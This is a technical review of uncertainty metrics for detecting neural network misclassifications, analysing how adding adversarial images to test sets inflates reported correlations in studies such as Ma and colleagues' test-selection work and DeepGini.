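# Evaluating uncertainty metrics for misclassification detection with adversarial test data

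## Error detection, uncertainty scores and adversarial inputs

Misclassification detection means finding a classifier's errors before anyone has checked its predictions. A program gives each input an uncertainty score, which should be higher when the prediction is more likely to be wrong, and ranks the inputs by score. The scores have two main uses. In test selection, people can label only some of the inputs, so they start with the highest-scoring ones to find as many errors as possible. In selective prediction, the system withholds its prediction when the score exceeds a threshold, and a person or a fallback takes over.

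Labelling test data takes a lot of human work. *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (Byun, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) notes that if correct answers could be generated automatically, there would be little need for a neural network. *DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019) cites the example of ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs that took more than 49,000 workers about nine years to produce.

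To learn which uncertainty score best detects errors, researchers need a labelled test set on which the classifier makes a fair number of errors. Accurate classifiers make few, so some researchers add adversarial inputs, which an algorithm has changed slightly to make the classifier err. A score that does well on such a test set may not do as well on the errors the classifier makes on unaltered inputs.

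### From probabilities to right and wrong answers

Most classifiers in this literature end in a softmax layer, which turns the network's raw outputs, the logits $z_1,\dots,z_C$, into probabilities $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$ over the $C$ classes. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability.

Suppose a network sorts photographs into cats, dogs and foxes. For a photograph of a cat, it gives the probabilities (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) and correctly predicts "cat". For a photograph of a dog, it gives (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) and wrongly predicts "cat". The highest probability, MaxP, is 0.90 for the correct prediction and 0.50 for the wrong one, so flagging every prediction with MaxP below 0.70 would catch the error.

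Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a classifier on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images. The classifier got 1.69% of the test images wrong, and its average MaxP on those errors was 86%. On random noise, its average MaxP was 91%. They attribute these high values to the exponential in the softmax, which magnifies small differences between logits. MaxP is therefore a misleading estimate of the probability that a prediction is correct. But wrong predictions still tended to have a lower MaxP than correct ones, which is enough to use MaxP for ranking predictions by how likely they are to be wrong.

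### Three tasks that use the same scores

A score such as MaxP can be used for at least three detection tasks, which differ in the label the score has to predict. In misclassification detection, the label is whether the classifier's prediction is correct. In adversarial detection, it is whether the input has been perturbed; *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), for example, uses uncertainty for this purpose. In out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the label is whether the input comes from outside the training distribution, as when a digit classifier receives a photograph of a lorry.

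The literature uses inconsistent terminology. Hu, Guo and colleagues counted 14 terms for misclassification detection alone in *Test Optimization in DNN Testing*, their survey of 90 papers. They excluded papers that only detect OOD inputs because a classifier may well classify such inputs correctly. Hendrycks and Gimpel covered errors and OOD inputs together, and adversarial detection in a separate paper. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) describes misclassification detection, OOD detection and selective classification as research fields that had worked separately, and benchmarks their scores against one another.

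Success at one task does not carry over to another. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a part-of-speech tagger on newspaper text and used MaxP to find its errors. A randomly chosen correct tag had a higher MaxP than a randomly chosen wrong one 96% of the time. When they used the same number to tell newspaper words from weblog words, the figure fell to 61%, not far above the 50% of a coin toss. (They warn that the weblog text was unusually close to the training text.)

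For adversarial inputs a small table makes the difference plain. Take 100 clean inputs, meaning inputs straight from the original data, and 100 adversarial ones, with invented but plausible counts:

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clean input | 90 ordinary correct predictions | 10 natural errors |
| Adversarial input | 40 failed attacks | 60 successful attacks |

Adversarial detection separates the rows (clean and adversarial inputs), while misclassification detection separates the columns (correct and wrong predictions). A detector that flags every adversarial input and nothing else is perfect at adversarial detection, but as an error detector it misses all 10 natural errors and raises 40 false alarms, one for each failed attack. Conversely, a detector that flags exactly the 70 errors misses the 40 failed attacks and wrongly flags 10 clean images when used for adversarial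 detection. An evaluation that pools the four cells and reports only the column totals cannot show how much of a score's success came from separating adversarial inputs from clean ones. *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Papadakis and colleagues, 2019) properly counts adversarial images that the classifier still gets right as correct predictions.

### The uncertainty scores

The cheapest scores use only the probabilities from a single pass through the network. The plainest is

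$$\text{MaxP}(x) = \max_i p_i(x),$$

where low values mean high uncertainty. Studies that want a number pointing the other way use $1-\text{MaxP}$. Entropy,

$$H(x) = -\sum_i p_i(x)\log p_i(x),$$

is zero when one class has all the probability and greatest when the classes share it equally. The Gini score, which Feng and colleagues named DeepGini, is

$$G(x) = 1-\sum_i p_i(x)^2.$$

$G$ is the probability that two classes drawn at random according to the network's probabilities differ. A fourth score is 1 minus the gap between the two highest probabilities, so a small gap counts as uncertain. The two photographs above have the following scores.

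| | Cat photograph, right | Dog photograph, wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MaxP | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Entropy (natural logarithm) | 0.39 | 0.94 |
| Gini | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| 1 minus the gap between the top two | 0.17 | 0.90 |

With only two classes, these scores are all functions of the larger probability and must rank inputs identically. In *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, Weiss and Tonella (2022) report the same result to two decimal places for all four scores on film reviews with two possible labels. With three or more classes, the scores can disagree. The outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same MaxP, but Gini ranks the second as more uncertain (0.625 against 0.5), while the gap score ranks the first as more uncertain. Feng and colleagues call entropy almost equivalent to Gini, their own score, which they chose because it is simpler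 to compute and justify.

Other scores run the network many times. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen neurons, and if it stays on at test time, each pass over the same input gives slightly different probabilities. With $k$ passes, let $P_i(x)$ be the collection of $k$ probabilities for class $i$. The variance score in Ma and colleagues is the average spread over the classes:

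$$\text{Var}(x) = \frac{1}{C}\sum_i \text{var}(P_i(x)).$$

MaxP is meant to reflect how far an input is from a class boundary, while the variance is meant to reflect the network's uncertainty about where that boundary is. A weighted version divides the variance by MaxP to use both.

Ma and colleagues also treat each dropout pass as a vote for one class. If $h_i$ is the share of votes for class $i$, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) score measures how far the votes are from an even split:

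$$\text{KL}(x) = \sum_i h_i \ln\frac{h_i}{1/C}.$$

With ten classes, the KL score is $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ for a unanimous vote, 1.61 for an even split between two classes, and 0 for an even split across all ten. A low KL score therefore means high uncertainty, as a low MaxP does. But the votes ignore how probable the winning class was, so if the same class wins every pass, the KL score is the same whether its probability is 0.51 or 0.99 each time.

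Surprise adequacy ignores the output probabilities, apart from the predicted class, and looks inside the network. It compares the activations $\alpha(x)$, the values of the neurons in a chosen layer or layers, with the activations that the training data produced. The distance-based version (DSA) finds the nearest training input $x_a$ of the class that the network predicts for $x$, and then the training input $x_b$ of any other class that lies nearest to $x_a$:

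$$\text{DSA}(x) = \frac{\lVert \alpha(x)-\alpha(x_a)\rVert}{\lVert \alpha(x_a)-\alpha(x_b)\rVert}.$$

If $x$ lies 2 units from $x_a$, and $x_a$ lies 4 units from $x_b$, the score is 0.5. If $x$ were 6 units from $x_a$ instead, the score would be 1.5, and $x$ would seem unusual for its predicted class. The likelihood-based version (LSA) estimates the density of the training activations around $\alpha(x)$ and takes the negative logarithm, so sparse regions score high. (Ma and colleagues print the density without the logarithm, which makes sparse regions score low.) Both versions measure novelty, so they are closer to OOD detection than to a direct estimate of error. DSA is also slow. On MNIST, Weiss and Tonella needed 1,060 seconds to rank a test set with it, 221 seconds with 200 dropout passes, and about one second with MaxP or Gini.

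### How the attacks work

An attack starts from an ordinary image and searches for a small change that makes the classifier err. The attack's stopping point matters most for an uncertainty score. A boundary-stopping attack ends as soon as the predicted label changes, so the image lies just across the decision boundary, where the old and new labels have nearly equal probabilities. A high-confidence attack continues until the model gives the wrong label a high probability.

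The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. Let $J(x,y)$ be the training loss, which is large when the network gives the true label $y$ a low probability. The attack moves every pixel by a fixed amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x,y)).$$

The fast gradient sign method stops after one step, whether or not the label has changed. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which introduced the method, reports that one network misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. About one attack in ten therefore failed, but the successful ones did not generally end near the decision boundary. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reproduces the standard example, in which a model recognises a panda with 57.7% confidence, then labels it a "gibbon"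 with 99.3% confidence after an invisible change. MaxP therefore rates the wrong prediction as much less likely to be an error than the correct one.

The basic iterative method (BIM) replaces the single step with several smaller ones and clips the result so that no pixel differs from its original value by more than $\epsilon$. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) reports that this works better than one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) also increases the training loss step by step, and it projects the image back into the permitted region after each step. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) notes that for a per-pixel limit, projection is the same as clipping. Unlike BIM, PGD usually starts from a random point near the image. Both normally run for a set number of steps and keep raising the loss after the predicted label has changed,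 which tends to make them high-confidence attacks when $\epsilon$ is large.

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) is designed to change few pixels, with no limit on how much each one changes. It finds the pixels that would most raise the output for a chosen wrong label and lower the others, changes them, and repeats until the classifier predicts that label or the attack reaches its pixel limit. DeepFool searches for the smallest change to the image in Euclidean distance. According to *Unifying Bilateral Filtering and Adversarial Training for Robust Neural Networks* (2018), it replaces the classifier with a linear approximation, alters the image, and repeats until the classifier errs. Both attacks are boundary-stopping in their standard form.

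The Carlini-Wagner attack also minimises the size of the change $\delta$, but its objective has a second term that rewards the wrong label:

$$\min_\delta\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t} Z_i(x+\delta) - Z_t(x+\delta),\ -\kappa\Big).$$

Here $Z_i$ is the logit for class $i$, $t$ is the wrong label the attacker wants, and $c$ balances the two terms. Once the logit for $t$ exceeds every other logit by $\kappa$, the second term is at its minimum, and the optimiser can reduce the loss only by shrinking the change. With $\kappa = 0$ the result lies just over the decision boundary, and a larger $\kappa$ gives a high-confidence attack. The search runs for a set number of steps and keeps the smallest successful change.

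An attack's name therefore does not fully determine where its images lie relative to the decision boundary. FGSM is normally a one-step method, but Ma and colleagues describe their version, like their Carlini-Wagner attack, as altering an image repeatedly until the attack succeeds, so it stops once the image crosses the boundary. None of these attacks' objectives includes an uncertainty score. An attacker who knows which score or detector is in use can target that too, which makes the attack adaptive.

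### Measures of a ranking

Take six inputs, ordered by $1-\text{MaxP}$ from most to least uncertain: 0.60 (wrong), 0.45 (right), 0.40 (wrong), 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 (all right).

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct prediction, with ties counted as half. For example, two errors and four correct predictions make eight pairs. If the first error scores higher than all four correct predictions and the second scores higher than three, AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5. The hypothetical detector that flags every adversarial input in the two-by-two table has an AUROC of 0.77 for error detection on the pooled inputs, but exactly 0.5 on the clean inputs alone.

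Kendall's tau-b is a rank correlation, which Ma and colleagues compute between the score and a right-or-wrong label. They chose it because it depends only on order and so does not presuppose any particular labelling budget. With $P$ pairs in the proper order, $Q$ in the reverse order, and $T$ and $U$ pairs tied on one quantity or the other,

$$\tau_b = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+T)(P+Q+U)}}.$$

The six inputs give $P=7$ and $Q=1$. Another seven pairs tie on the label, because both predictions are right or both are wrong. Tau-b is then $6/\sqrt{8\times 15}$, about 0.55, compared with 0.73 for a flawless ranking. A label with two values produces so many ties that tau-b cannot reach 1 unless the score has matching ties. The maximum depends on the error share, the fraction of the test set that the classifier gets wrong.

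Average precision is calculated by taking, at each error in the ranking, the fraction of inputs up to that point that were errors, and averaging these fractions. Here they are 1/1 and 2/3, which average 0.83. Average precision summarises the precision-recall curve, and its chance level is the share of inputs that are errors. It can differ widely from AUROC. For the MNIST classifier of Hendrycks and Gimpel, AUROC was 97%, but the area under the precision-recall curve for errors was 48%, against a chance level of 1.7%.

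A tester with a budget may simply count errors found. Labelling the top two inputs finds one of the two errors, and labelling three finds both. Hu and colleagues warn that the raw count, or the share of labelled inputs that turn out to be errors, stops distinguishing methods when errors outnumber the budget, since several methods can then fill the budget with errors. Some studies divide the count by the budget or the total number of errors, whichever is smaller. Others average over all budgets with the Average Percentage of Fault-Detection (APFD):

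$$\text{APFD} = 1-\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} o_i}{kn}+\frac{1}{2n},$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs, $k$ the number of errors and $o_i$ the position of the $i$-th error. The six inputs give 0.75. Feng and colleagues rescale APFD so that the worst possible order gets 0 and the best gets 1, and this turns 0.75 into 0.875. The match with AUROC is no accident: when no scores tie, rescaled APFD and AUROC are the same quantity. It is easy to miss, because the two research communities seldom share measures. Hu and colleagues found receiver operating characteristics in 12 of 13 machine learning papers on this task and in only two of 25 from software engineering.

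The risk-coverage curve is the natural way to picture selective prediction. Coverage is the share of inputs the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. If the system answers all six inputs, the risk is 33%. Declining the most uncertain input lowers the risk to 20%, declining two raises it to 25% because the second was a correct prediction, and declining three lowers it to zero. The area under this curve (AURC) is lower for better systems, and *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* argues for it as the common measure across fields. Unlike AUROC, AURC depends on how many errors the classifier makes as well as how well it ranks them.

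### Why testers add adversarial images

A classifier with 99% accuracy makes about 100 errors on 10,000 test images. The three MNIST networks in Ma and colleagues had accuracies from 98.51% to 99.57%, or 149 to 43 errors, which is few for comparing scores. If the true AUROC is 0.97, the standard error is about 0.012 with 100 errors and 0.018 with 43, by a standard approximation, so two scores that differ by 0.01 can easily rank in the opposite order on another test set. Comparing the scores on the same images removes some of the noise, but the result still depends on the same small set of errors. Collecting 10,000 natural errors from a 99% accurate classifier would require labelling about a million images.

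Adversarial images provide more test data with almost no extra labelling. The change to each image is too small to make a person read a 7 as a 1, so the new image keeps the label of the original. In 12 hours of computing, Feng and colleagues made 39,705 adversarial images for an MNIST network whose ordinary test set held 10,000 images. They also used adversarial images in their retraining experiment, where they added high-ranked images to the training data and measured the gain in accuracy. Accuracy on the original tests was already above 90%, or even 95%, which left too little room to see an improvement. Ma and colleagues wanted more data for studying how well scores reveal errors, and they add that a selection score should withstand adversarial inputs anyway.

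If a deployed system may face attackers, its uncertainty score has to detect adversarial errors, so it makes sense to test on them. When adversarial errors are used only as a substitute for natural errors that are too rare to collect, the test is valid only to the extent that the score behaves the same way on both.

Weiss and Tonella doubted that it does. They grant that adversarial images are easy to make and sure to be misclassified (which holds for attacks that run until they succeed, though not for one-step FGSM), but they used images with noise, blur and other corruptions instead. They argue that most attacks change the input only enough to flip the label, so the wrong class wins narrowly and the other classes keep a fairly high probability. This makes the errors easy to detect with MaxP, entropy and Gini, which are computed from those probabilities. The argument fits attacks that stop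 at the decision boundary, but not the gibbon at 99.3%, an adversarial error that the same scores would place near the bottom of the list.

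## Experiments that add adversarial images to a clean test set

The doubt about adversarial test data comes from a comparison by Ma and colleagues. They measured how well several scores picked out a network's errors on a clean test set, then added adversarial images to it and measured again. Nearly all the correlations for the uncertainty scores went up, and those for MaxP often doubled. They reported the experiment in an April 2019 preprint and again in a journal version with more networks, more attacks and some different formulas.

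### The April 2019 preprint

The preprint covers two networks. One is a VGG-type network, a standard image classifier cut down to ten layers, which reached 92.32% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The other is a small network with 92.88% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of grey-scale pictures of clothing, also in ten classes. Ma and colleagues left out the handwritten digits of MNIST as too easy. (Confusingly, they then label Fashion-MNIST "MNIST" in their tables.)

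Each clean test set holds 10,000 images. For every image, the researchers computed MaxP, the two surprise scores and three scores based on 50 dropout passes, and they correlated each score with whether the prediction was right. Then they ran DeepFool, FGSM and JSMA separately and pooled each attack's images with the clean ones. The table gives Kendall correlations, with signs adjusted so that a positive number means the score correlates with correctness in the expected direction.

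| Score | CIFAR-10, clean | + DeepFool | + FGSM | + JSMA | Fashion-MNIST, clean | + DeepFool | + FGSM | + JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxP | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| KL | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Variance | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Weighted variance | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
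| LSA | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| DSA | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

On CIFAR-10, adding adversarial images doubles MaxP's correlation, and the choice of attack makes little difference. On Fashion-MNIST, FGSM and JSMA images also double it, but DeepFool images raise it only to 0.43. This is odd because DeepFool stops at the decision boundary, so MaxP should easily detect the errors it causes.

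The added images also change which score looks best. On clean CIFAR-10 images, KL beats MaxP by about 0.10, but with DeepFool images in the test set, MaxP beats KL by 0.08. A tester relying on the DeepFool results would choose MaxP, the weaker of the two for natural errors.

Ma and colleagues also sorted the clean test images from most to least uncertain and computed the network's accuracy on the first tenth, the first two tenths, and so on. With a good score, accuracy should start low and rise as easier images are added. It did so for all the uncertainty scores, but it dipped partway with LSA and fell in the second half with DSA. The surprise scores therefore did badly on natural errors by this test too.

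The size of the mixed test sets is unclear. Ma and colleagues write in the method section that each attack doubled the test set, which would mean 10,000 adversarial images, but in the caption above the results they give 10,000 real and 5,000 adversarial images. If every attack succeeded, errors would make up about 54% of a doubled CIFAR-10 test set and 38% of the smaller one, compared with 8% of the clean images. The maximum possible tau-b changes with the share of errors.

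### The journal version

For the journal version, Ma and colleagues added MNIST back and trained eight networks. They used three designs for both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST: a plain multilayer perceptron (MLP), the small convolutional network LeNet, and a LeNet with more filters (WLeNet). For CIFAR-10, they used two larger networks, NetInNet and VGG10. They also added BIM and the Carlini-Wagner attack to the preprint's three attacks, for a total of 40 mixed test sets. They generated 10,000 images per network with four of the attacks, but only 1,000 with Carlini-Wagner because it was slow, taking more than a day on a computing cluster.

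They also added neuron coverage as a baseline. For a single image, this is the share of the network's neurons that the image activates. In the next table, each mixed column gives the lowest and highest Kendall correlation across the five attacks.

| Network and data | Accuracy | MaxP, clean | MaxP, mixed | DSA, clean | DSA, mixed | Neuron coverage, clean | Neuron coverage, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
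| MLP, MNIST | 98.51% | 0.28 | 0.76 to 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.64 to 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.10 to 0.42 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 99.05% | 0.21 | 0.76 to 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.61 to 0.69 | −0.04 | −0.28 to −0.13 |
| WLeNet, MNIST | 99.57% | 0.10 | 0.71 to 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.69 to 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.53 to 0.62 |
| MLP, Fashion-MNIST | 89.33% | 0.35 | 0.65 to 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.58 to 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.20 to 0.48 |
| LeNet, Fashion-MNIST | 89.99% | 0.34 | 0.64 to 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.51 to 0.60 | −0.02 | −0.13 to −0.09 |
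| WLeNet, Fashion-MNIST | 92.88% | 0.31 | 0.67 to 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.62 to 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.36 to 0.42 |
| VGG10, CIFAR-10 | 91.99% | 0.36 | 0.70 to 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.47 to 0.50 | −0.01 | −0.02 to 0.02 |
| NetInNet, CIFAR-10 | 90.77% | 0.34 | 0.67 to 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.59 to 0.61 | −0.02 | −0.07 to −0.04 |

MaxP's correlation is between 0.10 and 0.36 on clean test sets and between 0.64 and 0.78 on sets that mix clean and adversarial images. It rises most for WLeNet on MNIST, the most accurate network. For any one network, it varies by less than 0.03 across the five attacks. The Carlini-Wagner sets give the same values as the others despite having a tenth as many adversarial images, which is surprising because the measure depends on the share of errors.

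DSA gains as much as MaxP does. On WLeNet with MNIST, it rises from 0.09, which is close to useless, to 0.70, almost level with MaxP. Neuron coverage is erratic. It rises from 0.07 to as much as 0.62 on the same network, becomes clearly negative on LeNet, and stays near zero on both CIFAR-10 networks. A negative value means that misclassified images tended to activate fewer neurons than correctly classified ones, which is the opposite of what a tester who selects for high coverage wants.

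Apart from the coverage measures, nearly all metrics had stronger correlations on the mixed data, though Ma and colleagues write that all of them did. The correlation for LSA on the Fashion-MNIST perceptron falls from 0.04 to −0.06 with FGSM. For KL on VGG10, it barely changes with BIM (0.34 to 0.35) and falls to 0.33 with Carlini-Wagner, while the correlation for MaxP on the same images roughly doubles.

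Ma and colleagues recommend MaxP as the best all-round score for finding errors, whether the images are real or adversarial. On clean images, KL has the highest correlation on five of the eight networks and MaxP on three. MaxP leads in 27 of the 40 mixed test sets and KL in the other 13, in some cases by 0.001. MaxP's overall lead therefore depends largely on the adversarial images, though it is still a strong score on clean data.

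The journal version also overturns the preprint's finding that DSA had almost no relation to error on CIFAR-10 (0.01). On a very similar VGG network, DSA reaches 0.27 on clean images. For the preprint, Ma and colleagues divided by the distance from the test image itself to the nearest training image of another class, whereas the journal version uses the inventors' formula. They also replaced their own code with published code. The preprint's near-zero figures for DSA probably reflect its formula and code more than any real weakness in the metric.

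### Two inferences from the rise

Ma and colleagues explain the stronger correlations in almost the same words in both versions. They write that adversarial images contain "some form of artificial noise that the classifier never experienced during training", and that this noise makes the classifier less confident. Since the classifier also misclassifies these images, low confidence and error coincide more often than on natural images. They infer that adversarial data "do not form a challenging scenario to evaluate test selection methods".

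The correlations support the practical part of this claim better than the causal part. A score whose correlation rises from 0.10 on natural errors to 0.72 when adversarial errors are added has plainly not passed a harder test. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of the noise, because the added images differ from the clean ones in several ways at once. An algorithm has perturbed them, they lie wherever the attack stopped, and the network misclassifies them, whereas it classifies more than 89% of the clean images correctly. Adding them also multiplies the share of errors, which can change tau-b even if the score ranks errors against correct predictions equally well.

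The cell for failed attacks in the two-by-two table of clean and adversarial inputs is empty, because both versions describe the added images as misclassified. A score that only detected the perturbation would therefore get full credit for detecting errors. Ma and colleagues raise this possibility, and when they tested the scores on adversarial images alone, most were worse at distinguishing correct from incorrect predictions.

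In the discussion at the end of the journal version, Ma and colleagues offer a somewhat different explanation, close to Weiss and Tonella's. In their account, most attacks seek a small change and do not aim for a confident wrong answer, so the uncertainty comes from where the attack stops. An attack that continues past the decision boundary should then produce confident errors. If unfamiliar noise were lowering confidence instead, a failed attack should also look uncertain, and a larger perturbation should look more uncertain still. The confident "gibbon" label on the panda is evidence against noise as a general cause, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that high-confidence errors can occur incidentally.

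The description "not challenging" also fits some scores better than others. For LeNet on MNIST, adversarial images made neuron coverage look worse than it had on clean data, so the mixed test set that was easy for MaxP was hard for neuron coverage. The journal version ends more cautiously, advising researchers to take care when using adversarial data in testing experiments because every score behaved differently on clean, adversarial and mixed data.

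### How the criticised studies used adversarial images

Both versions name DeepXplore, DeepGauge and surprise adequacy as earlier projects that had evaluated their methods on adversarial data. Ma and colleagues ranked a mixed test set and measured how well the ranking found errors, which none of those projects had quite done.

*DeepXplore* (2017), by Pei, Cao and colleagues, introduced neuron coverage, which measures a whole test set by the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one input. Their program takes several networks trained for the same task and alters an input until the networks disagree, while also trying to activate new neurons. They used adversarial images only for comparison. With the same number of inputs from each method, the program's images activated on average 33.2% more neurons than adversarial images and 34.4% more than randomly chosen test images.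 They also retrained three small digit classifiers with 100 added images of each kind, and the program's images improved accuracy by 1 to 3% more than adversarial or random ones. Neither experiment tests whether coverage can identify the images a network misclassifies.

DeepGauge (2018), by a different group whose first author is also called Ma, refined the idea. The review *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) describes it as a generalisation of neuron coverage to two levels, the individual neuron and the layer. One of its measures divides the range of outputs that a neuron showed in training into $k$ sections and counts how many sections the test set reaches. Another counts how many neurons the test set pushes outside their training range. According to Ma and colleagues, the DeepGauge group found that basic neuron coverage could not tell adversarial images from ordinary test data,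 and that their finer measures increased when adversarial images replaced the original ones. The attacks were FGSM, BIM, JSMA and Carlini-Wagner. In this design the adversarial images stand in for a more thorough test, and a measure is judged favourably if it responds to them. That response may reflect the perturbation just as well as the errors.

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, had already criticised earlier evaluations for concentrating on showing that the proposed criteria correlate with adversarial examples, instead of using the criteria for actual testing. Their own evaluation still relies on adversarial images in three ways.

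They first used the surprise values to detect adversarial images. For each of five attacks, they trained a logistic regression on the surprise values of 1,000 clean and 1,000 adversarial images and tested it on 9,000 of each. With DSA computed from all neurons, the AUROC for detecting adversarial images, rather than misclassified ones, ranged from 0.97 to 0.99 on MNIST and from 0.72 to 0.93 on CIFAR-10.

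The results also depended heavily on the layer used to compute LSA. On MNIST, LSA from one layer separated Carlini-Wagner images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.996. LSA from the last hidden layer had an AUROC of 0.38 because it scored the adversarial images as less surprising than the clean ones. Ma and colleagues used the last hidden layer throughout, which may have put LSA at a disadvantage in their comparison.

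Kim and colleagues then built mixed test sets for a different purpose, to measure how much of the range of surprise values a test set covers. They started with the 10,000 clean images, added 1,000 adversarial images from each attack in turn, and measured coverage after each addition. For DSA on MNIST, coverage rose from 46% to 72%, while plain neuron coverage rose only from 43% to 45%. Surprise coverage describes the test set as a whole and does not rank individual images.

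Third, they used surprise values to choose images for retraining. They drew 100 adversarial images from a narrow or a wide range of surprise values, trained the network for five more epochs (passes through the training data), and measured its accuracy on adversarial images. Drawing from the full range worked best in 13 of 23 configurations. The improvement of "up to 77.5%" in their abstract is relative. Accuracy against FGSM on MNIST was 15.6% after sampling from the narrowest range and 27.7% after sampling from the widest.

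Kim and colleagues ran one test on natural errors, which is the part of their paper closest to misclassification detection. They sorted the original MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images by surprise and found that accuracy was lower on the more surprising images in both datasets. This agrees with the positive correlations for DSA in the journal version of Ma and colleagues' paper but conflicts with the near-zero correlations in the preprint. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey of the field, lists how surprise on natural errors relates to surprise on adversarial images as a subject for future work.

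### DeepGini on clean and mixed test sets

DeepGini, from the same period, does rank a mixed test set in its evaluation. Feng and colleagues used four datasets, two networks per dataset, and the same four attacks as DeepGauge. They pooled the images from all four attacks, so they do not give separate results for each attack. They tabulate results only for LeNet-5 on MNIST and report similar trends for the other networks.

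The mixed test set for this network has about 50,000 images, four-fifths of them adversarial. Before retraining, the network misclassified every adversarial image, so about four in five images chosen at random would have revealed an error. With this many errors, even a perfect ordering has a raw APFD of only about 0.60. The values below are therefore rescaled APFD, which equals AUROC when no scores tie.

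| Ordering | Clean | Clean and adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Gini score | 0.984 | 0.991 |
| Neurons activated (threshold 0) | 0.638 | 0.340 |
| Neurons activated (threshold 0.75) | 0.385 | 0.307 |
| Coverage of LSA values | 0.658 | 0.503 |
| Coverage of DSA values | 0.658 | 0.490 |

The Gini score's AUROC rises by only 0.007, whereas the correlations in Ma and colleagues doubled. The score already ranked a natural error above a correct prediction 98.4% of the time, so it had little room to improve. Unlike tau-b, AUROC also doesn't depend on the share of errors.

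The comparison with the baselines changes much more. Gini's lead over the count of activated neurons grows from 0.35 on clean images to 0.65 on the mixture, almost entirely because the count's score drops to 0.34. At that level, the count ranks errors below correct predictions about two times in three, so the adversarial digits must have activated fewer neurons than the clean ones. The negative correlations that Ma and colleagues report for LeNet on MNIST also suggest this. Adding adversarial images can thus make a new score look better by lowering the baselines' results, even when its own result hardly changes.

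For the two surprise baselines, DSA and LSA, Feng and colleagues picked images that filled new sections of the range of surprise values, rather than sorting images by how surprising they were. Fewer than 1,000 images filled all the sections that the test set could reach, and the method then had no basis for ordering the remaining 48,000 or so. A largely random order would give a value near 0.5 on the mixture, so such a value is little evidence of how well DSA or LSA works as a score for individual images.

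In their retraining experiment, Feng and colleagues split each network's adversarial images in half, used the top-ranked tenth of one half as new training data and measured accuracy on the other half. Average accuracy over the eight networks was 0.96 with Gini's selection and between 0.83 and 0.85 with the coverage-based selections. The held-out images came from the same four attacks as the training images, so the gain is in resistance to those attacks. They report no accuracy on ordinary images for this experiment.

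## How the share of errors changes the measured result

The correlations that Ma and colleagues reported rose partly because the measure itself depends on the share of errors, which the added images increased (from 8% to 38% on CIFAR-10, if 5,000 were added). A short calculation gives an estimate of the size of this effect.

### The ceiling on tau-b

Take a test set of $N$ inputs with error share $p$, and suppose that no two inputs have the same uncertainty score. There are about $N^2/2$ pairs of inputs, of which $p(1-p)N^2$ contain one error and one correct prediction. Only these mixed pairs can be in the right or wrong order. If AUROC is $A$, a share $A$ of them are in the right order and $1-A$ in the wrong order, so the difference $P-Q$ in the numerator of tau-b is $(2A-1)\,p(1-p)N^2$. The denominator is the square root of the number of mixed pairs times the number of all pairs. This gives

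$$\tau_b \approx \frac{(2A-1)\,p(1-p)N^2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)N^2\cdot N^2/2}} = (2A-1)\sqrt{2p(1-p)}.$$

The same formula follows from two published results. *Connecting population-level AUC and latent scale-invariant R^2 via Semiparametric Gaussian Copula* (Dey and Zipunnikov, 2019) shows that AUROC equals $0.5+|\tau|/(4p(1-p))$, where $\tau$ is the original Kendall's tau, which does not correct for ties. *Rank-based approach for estimating correlations in mixed ordinal data* (Quan, Booth and Wells, 2018) gives the correction that converts this tau to tau-b.

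A perfect ranking has $A=1$, so the square root is the highest value that tau-b can reach without tied scores.

| Error share | 0.43% | 1% | 8% | 20% | 38% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on tau-b | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Tau-b when AUROC is 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

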